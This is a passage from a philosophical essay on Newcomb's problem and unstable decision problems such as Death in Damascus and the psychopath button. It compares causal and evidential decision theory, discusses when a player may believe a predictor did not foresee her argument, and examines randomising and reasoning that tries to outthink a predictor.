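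Brian Skyrms described how a deliberating agent could reach such a point. On Fusco's account of his approach, you average the causal values of the acts, weighting each by how likely you think you are to perform it. You then raise the probability of acts that are better than this average and lower the probability of those that are worse, update your beliefs about the prediction, and repeat. If you start at q = 0.5, staying is worth 5 and going 4, so you lean towards staying. If you lean as far as q = 0.6, staying is worth only 4.2 and going 4.8, so you lean back. Small enough corrections bring you to 0.5625. This is a deliberational equilibrium, a point where deliberation gives you no reason to move.

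### What to do at the balance point

The equilibrium determines how confident you should be, but not where you should go. Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, holds that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. Anyone who decides outright on Damascus or Aleppo can foresee regretting it. He and David Wallace therefore propose that deliberation end in a mixed decision, which gives each act a probability. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, objects that in many such cases their proposal depends on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility. He tentatively prefers James Joyce's approach, which produces a similar process of deliberation.

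In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce objects to making a binding choice before you have processed all the available information about what your acts would cause. In Death in Damascus, that information includes the evidence your leanings give about what is in Death's appointment book. After you account for this, the acts have equal causal value, so you have no causal reason to prefer either.

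This argument is stable, but only because it doesn't recommend a particular city. If you learn that Death expected you to deliberate to the balance point, you still don't know which city he expected you to choose, so you can remain indifferent. But if you set out for Aleppo, you lose that indifference, because you become surer on the way that you will arrive, and therefore that Death is there. In Fusco's version, where Death is practically infallible, you arrive certain that the other city would have been better. Unless you can resist reconsidering along the way, a mixed decision avoids regret only until you act on it.

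*Cheating Death in Damascus* goes further, arguing that causal decision theory works with too limited a set of hypotheses about how outcomes depend on what you do, and defending functional decision theory instead. If Death would have predicted your choice correctly whichever city you chose, going to Aleppo would only add the cost of travel, so you should stay. Someone who fully accepted that reasoning would have to stay even after reading "Damascus" in the appointment book. As with the visible million, she would be declining an evident gain, in this case escaping Death, because she believed that the book would have said "Aleppo" if she had gone there.

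### The psychopath button

The philosopher Andy Egan argued in 2007 that unstable cases refute causal decision theory. In his best-known example, you can press a button that kills every psychopath. You would like to live in a world without psychopaths, though not enough to die for it. You are fairly sure you aren't one, but you believe that almost nobody except a psychopath would press the button. Pressing it can't turn you into a psychopath, so causal decision theory seems to let you rely on your present confidence and press, even though you will almost certainly die if you do.

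Suppose refraining is worth 0, and pressing is worth 10 if you are not a psychopath and −90 if you are. Suppose also that the probability that you are a psychopath is 0.95 given that you press and 0.05 given that you refrain. Then the expected value of pressing is 5 while you expect to refrain, but falls to −85 once you have decided to press.

According to Joyce, Egan misapplied the theory by stopping at the first of these calculations. Wolfgang Schwarz makes a related point about agents whose beliefs respond to their own deliberation. Such an agent couldn't decide to press, because by then refraining would look much better. If she leaned towards refraining, she would still be confident that she wasn't a psychopath, so pressing would look better and she couldn't decide to refrain either. With the numbers above, the two options look equally good when she gives a probability of 0.1 to being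 a psychopath and 1 in 18 to pressing.

This answers the charge that causal decision theory simply recommends pressing. But many people think you should not press at all, and this answer doesn't give that result. Both acts are worth 0 at the balance point, so the causal standard permits you to press, even though you will probably die if you do. A mixed decision would have you press about once in 18 such cases.

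Other philosophers have tried to remove the remaining discomfort without abandoning the theory. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if the options you choose among are intentions. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, suggests that risk aversion explains some of the example's force. A player so cautious that she treats the loss as 200 instead of 90 would value pressing at −0.5 even while she expected to refrain, so refraining would be ratifiable. This works only if she is cautious enough, and a larger reward for pressing would bring the problem back.

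Egan also described a case in which someone considers shooting a rival, but the brain lesion that makes people attempt murder also makes them miss. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* defends unmodified causal decision theory in this case with a reply it calls the Simple Response. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, accepts Egan's cases as counterexamples and devises a new theory that stays as close to causal decision theory as possible while handling them.

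### Newcomb insurance

Neal doubts that some unstable problems could arise at all. His example is Newcomb insurance, a game that Arif Ahmed devised. The opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take one box and nothing otherwise, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing, but before looking inside, you must bet on whether the predictor was right about your choice. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. You know about the bet from the start. The total payoffs are:

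| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Take two, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Take two, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

If you choose a whole plan in advance, dominance rules out both plans that end with betting "right", because for each of them another plan pays $50 more whatever the prediction was. But if the predictor is 80% accurate and you consider the bet only when you reach it, betting "right" gains $5 on average and betting "wrong" loses $5. You therefore bet "right" and end up with a plan you would have rejected at the start. Ahmed used this result against two-boxers who tell one-boxers that they could have done better, since anyone who follows the causal standard one step at a time in Newcomb insurance could also have done better.

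Choosing a plan in advance leads to instability instead. Taking one box and betting "wrong" is worth $75 for certain. Taking both boxes and betting "wrong" is worth $135 if you have decided on one box, but only $15 if you have decided on two. The two options are worth the same when the probability that the predictor expected one box is one half.

Neal imagines a player in this position with a display showing her current choice, a button that switches it, and a hidden timer that eventually makes it final. Whenever she leans one way she has a reason to switch, so she goes back and forth around the balance point, and her final choice depends on exactly when the timer stops. If the predictor can't anticipate when that will be, and is equally likely to have predicted either choice, it will be right half the time, however often she ends up taking one box. But the game requires her to believe that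 its accuracy is above 75%.

A predictor could still be 80% accurate about players in general, many of whom don't reason this way. A player who knows that she does should not apply that figure to herself. Neal concludes that only a detailed simulation of her thoughts could make it apply. She might then be the simulation herself, and the only ratifiable plan would be to take one box and bet "right". That plan would be worth nearly $125, and the evidential standard also recommends it. Neal questions whether any simulation could be that accurate about a process so sensitive to small disturbances.

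He leaves open how far the argument extends to other unstable problems. Death in Damascus looks vulnerable to it. If you waver around the balance point and Death can't anticipate where you will stop, he can be right at most 55% of the time, but in the example he is supposed to be right 90% of the time.

### When both choices are ratifiable

In some cases, deciding on either act makes that act look better, which is the opposite of instability. In one of Fusco's examples, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. Both acts are ratifiable, and an argument for either is stable, because if you learn that the predictor expected it to persuade you, you can infer that the money is in the town you chose.

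What you do may then depend on where your deliberation starts. If you begin 75% sure that you will stay, staying is worth $7.50 and going $3.75. Skyrms's procedure makes you steadily surer of staying, and you collect $10. Fusco would rather let deliberation pass through a worse position to reach a better one, since she sees no reason to miss the $15 just because you started out closer to the $10. As you come to expect to go, your average expected payoff falls from about $6.56 to $6 before it climbs to $15.

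Fusco developed these examples to answer a dilemma from Adam Elga (2022), who built on work by Ahmed. In Elga's dilemma, the laws of nature take the predictor's place. It consists of two problems, and in both you are confident in a deterministic theory of physics. In the first, raising your hand is a bet that the theory is true and keeping it down is a bet that it is false, so raising it seems right. The second is a Newcomb problem in which you get a million if the distant past was such that, according to the theory, you would raise your hand, and an extra thousand if you keep it down. A causal theorist keeps it down.

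Elga proved that no single set of probabilities can support both answers. The bet on the theory is better only if the theory is more likely to be true, supposing you raise your hand, than to be false, supposing you don't. If you raise your hand and the theory is true, the past was of the hand-raising kind. If you keep your hand down and the past was of that kind, the theory is false. A hand-raising past must therefore be more likely supposing you raise your hand than supposing you don't. But the causal case for keeping your hand down requires such a past to be equally likely either way, because your hand has no effect on the past.

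Fusco accepts the proof but denies that you evaluate both problems with the same probabilities. Different prizes lead you to expect different choices, and those expectations change your beliefs about what the predictor predicted. Fusco illustrates this with a second New Jersey problem. A predictor has put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay in Hoboken. Whatever she predicted, $5 is waiting in Secaucus, so going there leaves you $5 better off. You start both New Jersey problems 75% confident that you will stay, but you stay in the first and go in the second. By the time you act, your beliefs about the prediction differ between the two problems, so there is no contradiction.

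If you faced both New Jersey problems at once, you would have one new decision with combined payoffs. Going would be worth $23.75 and staying $22.50, but going would no longer dominate staying, so the combined decision would not be a Newcomb problem.

One objection to this reply is that wanting a prize shouldn't change what you believe. Fusco calls this case a modest exception to that rule. What you learn about the prizes is evidence about what you will do, and therefore about what was predicted. But the reply requires you to have probabilities for your own acts while you are still choosing among them.

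### Outcomes that survive prediction

Fourny and colleagues apply a test like stability to the outcome of a whole game. In the games they consider, players move in turn, see every earlier move and are never indifferent between outcomes. The players also believe that they predict one another perfectly and that they would still have done so if someone had chosen differently. A perfect prediction equilibrium is an outcome that the players would still bring about if they all knew in advance that it was coming.

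In one of their examples, Peter can refuse to deal with Mary, in which case both get 0, or he can trust her. If he trusts her, she can cooperate, and both get 1, or she can cheat, and she gets 2 while he loses 1. The usual method starts from the last move. Mary would cheat, so Peter refuses and both get 0.

Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy instead first ask whether cheating could be the known outcome. If Peter knew that Mary was going to cheat, he would refuse, and she would never get the chance. The researchers therefore eliminate that outcome. Peter now chooses between payoffs of 0 and 1, so he trusts Mary, who can then only cooperate. Fourny, Reiche and Dupuy prove that every game of this kind has exactly one such equilibrium and that no other outcome is better for both players.

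Mary is in the same position as the player who can see the million. When her turn comes, Peter has already trusted her, and she would get 2 instead of 1 by cheating. On the causal standard, learning that Peter expected her to cooperate gives her a reason to cheat. She cooperates only because she believes that if she were going to cheat, Peter would have known and refused. Their equilibrium therefore depends on the same belief as one-boxing with transparent boxes, and anyone who thinks Peter's trust is already settled won't be persuaded by it.

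The method doesn't cover Death in Damascus, where you can't see Death's move before making your own. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny 2017) extends the approach to games without an order of moves, but these games may have no equilibrium. Fourny also points out that people who hear a prediction about themselves can act to make it false. A predictor that announces its predictions must therefore look for one that remains true after the announcement. "You will take both boxes" remains true for a player who follows the dominance argument, but "You will take one box" remains true only for a player who would leave the thousand even after learning that the other box holds the million. In Death in Damascus, a traveller who follows the causal standard would make any announced prediction false by going to the other city.

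## What evidence could show that an argument was not foreseen

In the standard game nobody announces the prediction, so a player who believes that the predictor did not foresee her argument needs some other ground. She might say that the argument is new, or that she met it only after the predictor had filled the boxes. She might also know something about herself that the predictor didn't, know how it predicts, or choose by tossing a coin. A player who follows the causal standard can take both boxes without any such ground, but one who follows the evidential standard needs f + h to be below 1.001. This requires her choice to be almost worthless as evidence about the prediction.

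### Missing the argument without missing the choice

Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and much else. A predictor there is right 80% of the time, and the players have no idea how. It may use church membership lists, library lending records or bowling scores. Suppose a resident thinks of an argument for two-boxing that nobody has ever put forward. A predictor that uses bowling scores can't have taken her argument into account. But if she takes both boxes, she should still think it 80% likely that the opaque one is empty, unless she has reason to think the scores are a worse guide to her choice than to other people's. On the evidential standard, one-boxing is worth $800,000 to her and two-boxing $201,000.

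Even if the new argument is what persuaded her, her bowling may still be related to her choice. The same argument might not persuade her neighbour, and whether it persuades her may depend on the upbringing that also made her a good or bad bowler. She therefore has to show both that the predictor did not foresee her argument and that whatever it relied on instead is unrelated to her choice.

Grant her the second point for now, and ask how sure she must be of the first. Let q be the chance that the predictor took her argument into account and was 90% accurate as a result. Otherwise its forecast had nothing to do with her choice, and it expected one-boxing with some probability p whatever she was going to do. Then:

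- h = 0.9q + p(1 − q)
- f = 0.9q + (1 − p)(1 − q)
- f + h = 1.8q + (1 − q) = 1 + 0.8q

The unknown p cancels out. Two-boxing has the higher evidential value only if 0.8q is less than the small prize divided by the large one, which is 0.001. So q must be below 0.00125, which means she has to be more than 99.875% sure that the predictor did not take her argument into account. If she is only 99% sure, one-boxing still raises her chance of the million by 0.8 percentage points, which is worth $8,000, at a cost of $1,000.

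The limit depends heavily on the prizes. With $100,000 in the transparent box it rises to 0.125, so two-boxing has the higher evidential value for a player who is 90% sure that the predictor missed her argument. This assumes that a predictor who missed the argument was guessing. If it was right 51% of the time on other grounds, then in the original game two-boxing has the lower evidential value even at q = 0.

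### A new argument, or one that came late

Neal considers a player who, while deliberating, thinks of an argument for two-boxing that seems to her particularly clever and unusual. She knows that the predictor can base its prediction only on her category, so she doubts that it expected her to take both boxes. Neal replies that the predictor can make this doubt harder to sustain by keeping its categories secret, or by using narrow categories in which a seemingly unusual characteristic is common.

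Players are also poor judges of what is unusual. Nozick found people almost evenly divided over the problem, and many of them thought the other half was just being silly. Neal takes this as evidence that those people did not know how common the opposing view was. A player who can't tell whether half of all players disagree with her has no good reason to be 99.875% sure that her argument is rare.

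Novelty would help if the argument would persuade anyone, whatever their background, and no earlier player had heard it. The player's choice would then be no evidence about her background, or about a prediction based on it. But people have disputed the existing arguments for decades, so she has little reason to think she has found one that would persuade everyone.

Meeting an argument after the predictor has filled the boxes is weaker evidence than it seems that the predictor didn't foresee it. Every player has time to think at that stage, and many will meet some argument then. On Neal's account, the predictor has to use deception to learn how often people in each category one-box, because people often act differently from how they answer hypothetical questions. It convinces a sample of people that they are playing the real game against a predictor of some stated accuracy, perhaps by bribing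 others to pose as satisfied past players, and watches what they take. If the results don't support the stated accuracy, it tries a lower figure on a new sample, and repeats this until they do. The people in these samples also believed while they deliberated that the boxes were already full or empty, and some of them presumably thought of arguments late too. The predictor's figures can therefore already include the effects of late arguments.

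If you first met an argument after the predictor examined you, that is evidence that it did not foresee the argument, provided it works only from what you were thinking at the time. Even this is disputable, because the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn holds that considering the question merely reveals a view you already had, so that in effect you decided before the prediction, even if you first heard of the game afterwards. If he is right, a predictor could have detected your answer before you met the argument for it. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. That seems correct, but others may still be able to predict a conclusion that is new to you.

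### What you know about yourself

Any player knows a great many things about herself that the predictor does not. Neal deals with this by making it part of the definition of Newcomb's problem that none of them matters. Write R for the predictor's accuracy, which he takes to be the same for both choices, and B for everything you know that might bear on how predictable you are. His knowledge condition is:

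P(the prediction is correct | you one-box, and B) = P(the prediction is correct | you two-box, and B) = R

B includes your history, whether you have a headache, and how your deliberation is going, for example that you first leaned towards one box or have just remembered Nozick's arguments. Ahmed similarly requires that the player have "no evidence that relevantly distinguishes him" from everyone else who faces the problem. Neal allows small departures from R because no real player could meet the condition exactly.

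The condition determines which group's record a player should use. She belongs to many groups, and the predictor may be more accurate for some than for others. Under the evidential standard, she should use everything she knows, so strictly she should compare herself with people who match her in every respect she knows of. That group usually contains only her and has no record, so she has to estimate the predictor's accuracy for people like her from its accuracy for people in general.

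High overall accuracy limits how large her group can be if the predictor can only guess about its members. Suppose the predictor is always right about everyone outside her group, and that her group is equally common among one-boxers and two-boxers. If the predictor is 90% accurate overall, a group it can only guess about can contain at most 20% of players. At 99.99%, the group can contain at most one player in 5,000. Neal therefore thinks the knowledge condition is easier to believe when the predictor is extremely reliable, but argues that it can also hold for a moderately reliable one.

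He works this out for a predictor that is 70% accurate and sorts players into two categories of equal size. You know your category and whether you have some trait that the predictor ignored, such as having read Nozick's paper. You also know how common the trait is, but have no idea how often people with or without it take one box. The accuracy you should expect in your own case then depends on what share of players have or lack the trait, as you do.

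| Share of players like you | Accuracy you should expect | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.735 | $735,000 | $266,000 |
| 60% | 0.725 | $725,000 | $276,000 |
| 50% | 0.700 | $700,000 | $301,000 |
| 40% | 0.662 | $662,000 | $339,000 |
| 20% | 0.562 | $562,000 | $439,000 |

A player in a minority that the predictor overlooked is harder to predict, because the overall record is weaker evidence about a small group than about a large one. But even in the bottom row, one-boxing is ahead by $123,000. Rarer traits would bring the accuracy closer to one half, but only because this player initially assumes that the habits of people with the trait are unrelated to those of others in their category. If she expects some resemblance, her choice is still evidence of what people in her category do, and therefore of what the predictor expected. If she has no idea whether people like her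 are common or rare, and nothing else distinguishes her groups from the others, the accuracy is again 0.7.

### Knowing how the predictor works

Knowledge of the predictor's method can fully justify the weak premise. For example, one predictor divides players into a large group and a small one, and expects everyone in the small group but only about 14% of the large group to one-box. A player who knows this and knows she is in the large group should think it 14% likely that the million is there, whichever act she performs. Her expected payoff is $140,000 from one-boxing and $141,000 from two-boxing. A player who knows she is in the small group can be sure the million is there, and she also gets $1,000 more by two-boxing.

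Neal says that these players no longer face Newcomb's problem, because what they know violates the knowledge condition. If the condition holds and R is above 0.5005, then f + h exceeds 1.001, so nobody who faces Newcomb's problem in his sense can justify even the weak premise. Players can still have the evidence. The definition excludes those who do because the two standards agree for them, which leaves no puzzle to solve.

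Partial knowledge has much less effect. A player who knows the categories, their sizes, how often people in each take one box and how often the predictor expects them to, but not which category she is in, should still put its accuracy at R. Her not knowing her own category is plausible if the predictor sorts people by brain volume or by variants of a gene, but implausible if it sorts them by height. A player who knows her own category and the sizes of them all, but has only rough ideas about how other people choose, may reach a figure quite different from R. In the most lopsided of Neal's worked cases, the predictor is 70% accurate overall and the player belongs to a category containing 20% of players. Before learning anything about the predictor's accuracy, she thought two-boxing was the more common choice in both categories. She should now put h at 0.769 and f at only 0.287. Their sum is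 1.056, the lowest in any of his tables, but one-boxing still has the higher expected value, at $769,000 against $714,000 for two-boxing.

Since this kind of knowledge makes two-boxing right, John Pollock concluded that you should two-box even without it. Suppose the predictor goes by a gene, and for $500 you can find out which variant you have. Pollock argued that because you would take both boxes whatever the test showed, you should take both without paying for it. Neal agrees, provided that such tests are too rare to spoil the predictor's data, and he thinks it irrational to pay for news when you already know you will act the same way whatever it is. Ahmed replies that you face different problems before and after the test. Your choice is a sign of what is in the box before the test but not after it, so different acts can be right. On the evidential standard, Ahmed's reply seems to me sound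 as far as the premise goes, because being able to buy evidence doesn't mean you have it.

### An experiment with a fictitious predictor

In one experiment, nobody foresaw the players' choices, and the players could not have known this. In *Thinking through uncertainty*, Shafir and Tversky (1992) studied how people choose when they don't know what an opponent has done. Neal reports that 40 participants answered several dozen questions about Prisoner's Dilemmas, games in which each of two players does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The participants then faced a Newcomb problem with 20 points in the first box and either 250 or nothing in the second. The experimenters told them that a program developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers and predicted their preference. They also said that, so far, 92% of people who took only the second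 box had found 250 points in it, compared with 17% of those who took both.

On those figures, one-boxing is worth 230 points and two-boxing 62.5. 65% of the participants took one box and 35% took both. But there was no program, and nobody had predicted anything about the participants. Any participant who claimed that the predictor had not foreseen her argument would therefore have been right, but would have had no evidence for it.

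Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky looked for a simple rule that would have predicted the choices from the earlier answers. Their rule correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that these figures are probably too high, since they chose the rule using the same 40 people on whom they measured its accuracy. Similar accuracy with new participants would be more than enough, because the threshold for f + h with these prizes is 1.08 and the rule's figures add up to 1.41. A program could reach those figures without representing how people reason about Newcomb's problem.

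But the experiment is a poor test of what a careful player would do. The points at stake were worth about a dollar, the session took about 40 minutes, and the participants seem to have spent little time deliberating. Shafir and Tversky regard such choices as a form of "quasi-magical thinking". They had found that some people who would refuse to cooperate if they knew their opponent's choice, whatever it was, cooperated when they didn't know it. They suspected that the same happens in Newcomb's problem.

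It is also unclear whether the participants thought the advertised accuracy applied to them in particular. Ahmed suggests that they took the program to be detecting their initial inclinations. If so, a participant who noticed her own inclination would already have the evidence that her choice was supposed to provide, and by the evidential standard she should take both boxes. Neal agrees with this inference but sees little reason to think the participants held that belief.

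### Knowing your own reasons

The philosopher Ellery Eells developed a general argument from the idea that a player's self-awareness can already give her whatever evidence her choice would provide about the prediction. In *Rational Decision and Causality*, he holds that two-boxing is correct and that defending it doesn't require giving up the evidential standard. If his argument works, every rational player who knows her own mind can justify the weak premise without any information about the predictor.

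In the standard example, smoking does no harm. A lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. Susan would enjoy smoking, and nearly everyone agrees that she should smoke. The evidential standard seems to forbid it, because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. But if the lesion works by giving people a desire to smoke, Susan can notice whether she has that desire. Once she has taken this into account, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Philosophers call this the tickle defence, after the tickle of desire.

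Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the key ideas of the general version:

1. A rational agent's choices depend only on her beliefs, her desires and her rational deliberation, and she knows this.
2. She is aware, or aware enough, of all of these.
3. She may sometimes fail to do what she has chosen, but any tendency to slip is the same in both directions.

Let K stand for everything she knows about her beliefs and desires. Eells concludes from the first two ideas that once she takes K into account, choosing one box gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The third idea extends this conclusion from what she chooses to what she does. Given K, the million is then equally likely to be there whichever act she performs, so f + h = 1 and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

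Susan's case differs from Newcomb's problem in a way that raises a problem for this argument. Newcomb's players all want money and know the rules, so they differ mainly in the principle they decide by, or in how well they apply it. Whatever allows the predictor to tell them apart may therefore affect their principles without affecting their desires. Eells answered that a common cause can't affect which principle a rational person uses. Neal objects that this requires every player to be perfectly rational and make no mistakes about decision theory. Such players would all make the same choice, and predicting it would take no skill. In any real population, careful people keep making mistakes about decision theory for decades, and each side believes it is the rational one.

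Ahmed rejects a lesion that works on people's principles for another reason. Such a lesion would have to make people smoke even if they had never heard of its connection with cancer. For them, causal and evidential reasoning recommend the same choice, so the lesion can't make them smoke by changing their principle. Neal replies with a story in which everyone knows about the connection and would like to smoke. Those with the lesion tend to reason causally and smoke, while the others tend to reason evidentially and abstain. No tickle reveals the lesion before the decision. Neal admits that the story is odd, but it is not much odder than the original.

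Armendt also doubts the first two ideas, but concentrates on the third, using a case from Bas van Fraassen. Two prisoners think so much alike that each one's choice is a good sign of the other's. Each may also slip and do the opposite of what he chose, and their slips are correlated. Since a slip doesn't come from a prisoner's beliefs, desires or deliberation, he can know all about those and still not know whether he will slip. His act therefore remains evidence about the other prisoner's act.

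Newcomb's problem has an equivalent case. Suppose one in a hundred players who decide to take both boxes fumbles and leaves with only the opaque one. Suppose also that the predictor detects half of these fumblers beforehand and never mistakes anyone else for a fumbler. For a player who has decided to take both boxes, h is 0.5 and f is 1. By the evidential standard she should prefer to fumble, although she knows her own reasons perfectly.

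In *Common Causes and Decision Theory* (1986), Eells and Sober base the defence on assumptions about rational deliberation instead of Eells's earlier assumptions about causes. As Armendt quotes them, they hold that an agent should treat the direction of a slip as random with respect to the outcome. If she thinks something will bring her act into line with the outcome however she deliberates, they say, then to that extent her problem isn't one for a theory of rational choice. Armendt accepts this for someone who can end up doing only one thing. If she could end up doing more than one, he sees no reason for her to stop deliberating rationally, and neither do I, since a player with a one-in-a-hundred chance of fumbling still has a decision to make.

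Nozick came close to this dispute in a 1969 endnote, where he listed the conditions his inherited-gene example would have to meet. The gene would have to give the man a tendency to decide on an academic career, and he would have to be unable to detect that tendency from his preferences. Deciding against that career would also have to be a good sign even if he did so on expected-utility grounds, that is, because it would be a good sign. Nozick wasn't sure that anyone could work out the details coherently. His doubt is reasonable, because the people in the statistics presumably chose their careers for ordinary reasons, unlike a man who gives up scholarship to improve his medical outlook.

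In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's record can remove this worry. Many past players may have taken one box precisely because doing so was good evidence that the million was there. If the predictor was as accurate about them as about everyone else, a player who reasons the same way has a suitable group to compare herself with. If the record includes no such players, she has some reason to doubt that it applies to her.

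### Letting a coin decide

A player who can't show that the predictor didn't foresee her argument might try to make her choice unpredictable. This is futile under Nozick's rule, because the predictor withholds the million from anyone it expects to randomise. It only has to foresee that she will toss a coin, not how the coin will land.

Neal shows what can happen without the rule. Suppose half the players take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two halves apart, but can't foresee any individual result, expects one-boxing from the first half and two-boxing from the second. It is right 80% of the time about each act. But a player who has settled on 0.8 can work out that the million is there. For her, h is 1 and f is 0, as the weak premise requires. Neal suggests relaxing his knowledge condition for such players, so that only the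 overall chance of a correct prediction has to equal R. She meets the relaxed condition because she will take one box 80% of the time.

Her expected winnings are $1,000,200, slightly more than a sure one-boxer gets, but only if she follows the randomising device. Once she knows that the million is there, by both standards she should ignore the device and take both boxes, and a predictor good enough to sort the players might have noticed if she were likely to do that. The device makes its own result unpredictable, but her willingness to follow it is as predictable as any other choice.

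The computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed another rule, under which a predictor that expects you to one-box with probability p puts the million in the box with probability p. The evidential standard then recommends setting p at 1 and the causal standard recommends 0, so the two still disagree and neither recommends randomising. Randomising in your head is even less secure against prediction. For example, you could take one box if the digits of your phone number add up to an even number. Neal notes that you are unlikely to know whether they do until you work it out, but a predictor with a phone directory could work it out too.

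Unpredictability is worth much more when the predictor is trying to catch you. Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" adds a merchant to Death in Damascus. For a small fee he will toss a coin that even Death can't predict, and you can let it choose the city. Lu, in *On Dicing with Death*, sets out the calculation with survival worth 10, death 0 and no cost of travel. If d is the probability that Death is in Damascus, the causal values are:

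- Staying in Damascus: 10(1 − d)
- Going to Aleppo: 10d
- Paying for the coin: 5 minus the fee

At least one of staying and going is always worth 5 or more, so on the causal standard paying for the coin is never the best option. Yet the coin gives you an even chance of survival, while people who pick a city for themselves almost always die. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theory is false.

*Dicing with death*, a post on Wolfgang Schwarz's blog with the same title as Ahmed's paper, replies that a causal player can't settle on either city. If she ends up undecided, something other than deliberation has to break the tie, and from her point of view that is also a chance device. Much then depends on which devices Death can predict.

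| What Death can predict | Average for an undecided causal player | Average for an evidential player |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how her indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how her indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's argument depends on the case in the third row. The post argues that the causal standard does not recommend staying undecided in that case, because someone who is undecided can be certain that Death will find her. Neither choosing a city nor staying undecided is then stable. Buying the coin is also unstable, since a player who is sure she will buy it would do slightly better by going straight to Aleppo and keeping the fee. The post allows that buying the coin may still be the best of the unstable options, but it changes the fee to the loss of both your arms to weaken the intuition that buying is obviously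 right.

Lu asks how Death could predict people so well and yet be unable to predict a coin toss. The story is incomplete without some explanation of his powers, and under the explanations that Lu considers, it is no longer clear that you should pay. Anyone who randomises to justify the premise of unforeseen use likewise needs a reason to believe that the predictor can't foresee her device. Saying that nobody could predict it is a guess about the predictor's abilities as well as about the coin.

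### Players who felt unpredictable

In *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw*, John Leslie imagines being predicted correctly even though his choices seem unpredictable to him. He has played Newcomb's game 20,000 times, always deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could. Each time, he found a message in the opaque box from a Professor Laplace, who had correctly predicted his choice. Leslie explains that a person who tries to choose at random may be responding to trivial things in the surroundings, which a sufficiently detailed model would include. He doesn't think anyone could build such a model in practice, because scanning a brain that thoroughly would probably destroy it and tiny errors in the data would soon grow into large ones.

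A real predictor would therefore be less accurate than Professor Laplace, but it might be no less accurate with people who feel unpredictable than with people who don't. The feeling is another private fact, like the headache or the clever argument. It supports the premise only if the predictor was less accurate about past players who felt the same way. To find that out, somebody would have to ask players how they felt before they opened the box, and then compare the predictor's accuracy for the two groups.

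With the usual prizes, a modest drop in the predictor's accuracy would not justify taking both boxes. If the predictor is right about 90% of players in general and 60% of those who feel unpredictable, a player with the feeling should still take one box by the evidential standard. To take both, she needs evidence that the accuracy for people like her is below 50.05%. Even if the predictor were only guessing about them, and exactly half its guesses in the sample were right, it would take about 2.7 million such players to rule out an accuracy that high with 95% confidence. With $100,000 in the transparent box, about 270 players would be enough.

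## Whether relying on the premise makes it false

Evidence about earlier players can't support the premise of unforeseen use if a player makes the premise false by relying on it. Whether she does depends on how the predictor works. Suppose a player has always intended to take one box, but while deliberating she thinks of this argument:

1. Without this argument I would take one box, and the predictor would have expected that.
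2. The predictor did not foresee my using this argument.
3. So it expected me to take one box, and the opaque box holds the million.
4. So I will get $1,001,000 if I take both boxes and $1,000,000 if I take one.
5. So I should take both.

This is the outwitting argument with reasons added for its first step. Now suppose the predictor reproduces her reasoning. It builds a model that starts with her beliefs and goes through the same steps, and it predicts whatever the model decides. Then:

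- She accepts premise 2 as she deliberates.
- The model started with the same beliefs, so it accepted premise 2 as well.
- The model went on to step 5, so the predictor expected her to use this argument and left the opaque box empty.
- She uses the argument and takes both boxes. The predictor was right about her, so premise 2 is false.

She goes home with $1,000. Premise 2 isn't a contradiction, because it would have been true if she had considered the argument and rejected it. In that case the predictor couldn't have foreseen her using the argument, because she wouldn't have used it. The sentence "I am saying nothing" is similar, since it is true of most people most of the time but false whenever somebody says it.

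The model doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose it reproduces her reasoning correctly 99% of the time and otherwise leads the predictor to expect one-boxing. If she acts on premise 2, there is a 1% chance that it is true. Her expected winnings are then $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $11,000.

She might try to repair the argument by adding that the predictor did not foresee her adding premise 2 either. If true, this would support premise 2, because a predictor that didn't expect the premise could hardly have expected the argument containing it. But the model reproduces this addition too. She then needs to deny that the predictor foresaw the addition, then to deny that it foresaw this denial, and so on, and premise 2 is still false however far she continues. Claiming that the predictor foresaw none of her reasoning, including this very claim, doesn't help either, because the model would reproduce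 that claim as well.

This defeats her expectation of winning $1,001,000. The weak form of the premise, that she learns nothing about the prediction from her choice, is also false for such a predictor because f and h are both close to 1, whether or not she relies on it. But the dominance argument has no premise about what the predictor expected, so it still holds unless the player might herself be the model.

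If the predictor instead looks only at bowling scores, premise 2 can be true even while she acts on it. There is no regress, because this one fact about the predictor's method also makes all the further denials true. Premise 1 is now the weak point, because her scores may have led the predictor to expect two-boxing even though she had always meant to take one box.

### Working out the prediction and doing the opposite

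Against a predictor that does model her reasoning, a player might hope to think further than the model can follow. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued that a suitably motivated person could defeat any predictor this way, however much it knew about him. Scriven's argument has three conditions:

- The person chooses rationally between at least two options, and is able to take any of them.
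- He gains more by doing something unpredicted than he could lose by taking a worse option.
- He knows what information the predictor has, and he has the time and the means to work out what it implies before he must choose.

Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the chooser will take a certain option. The chooser works out the same implication and takes a different option, which contradicts the supposition. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. With two options, this strategy always beats the predictor, whereas tossing a coin would beat it only half the time.

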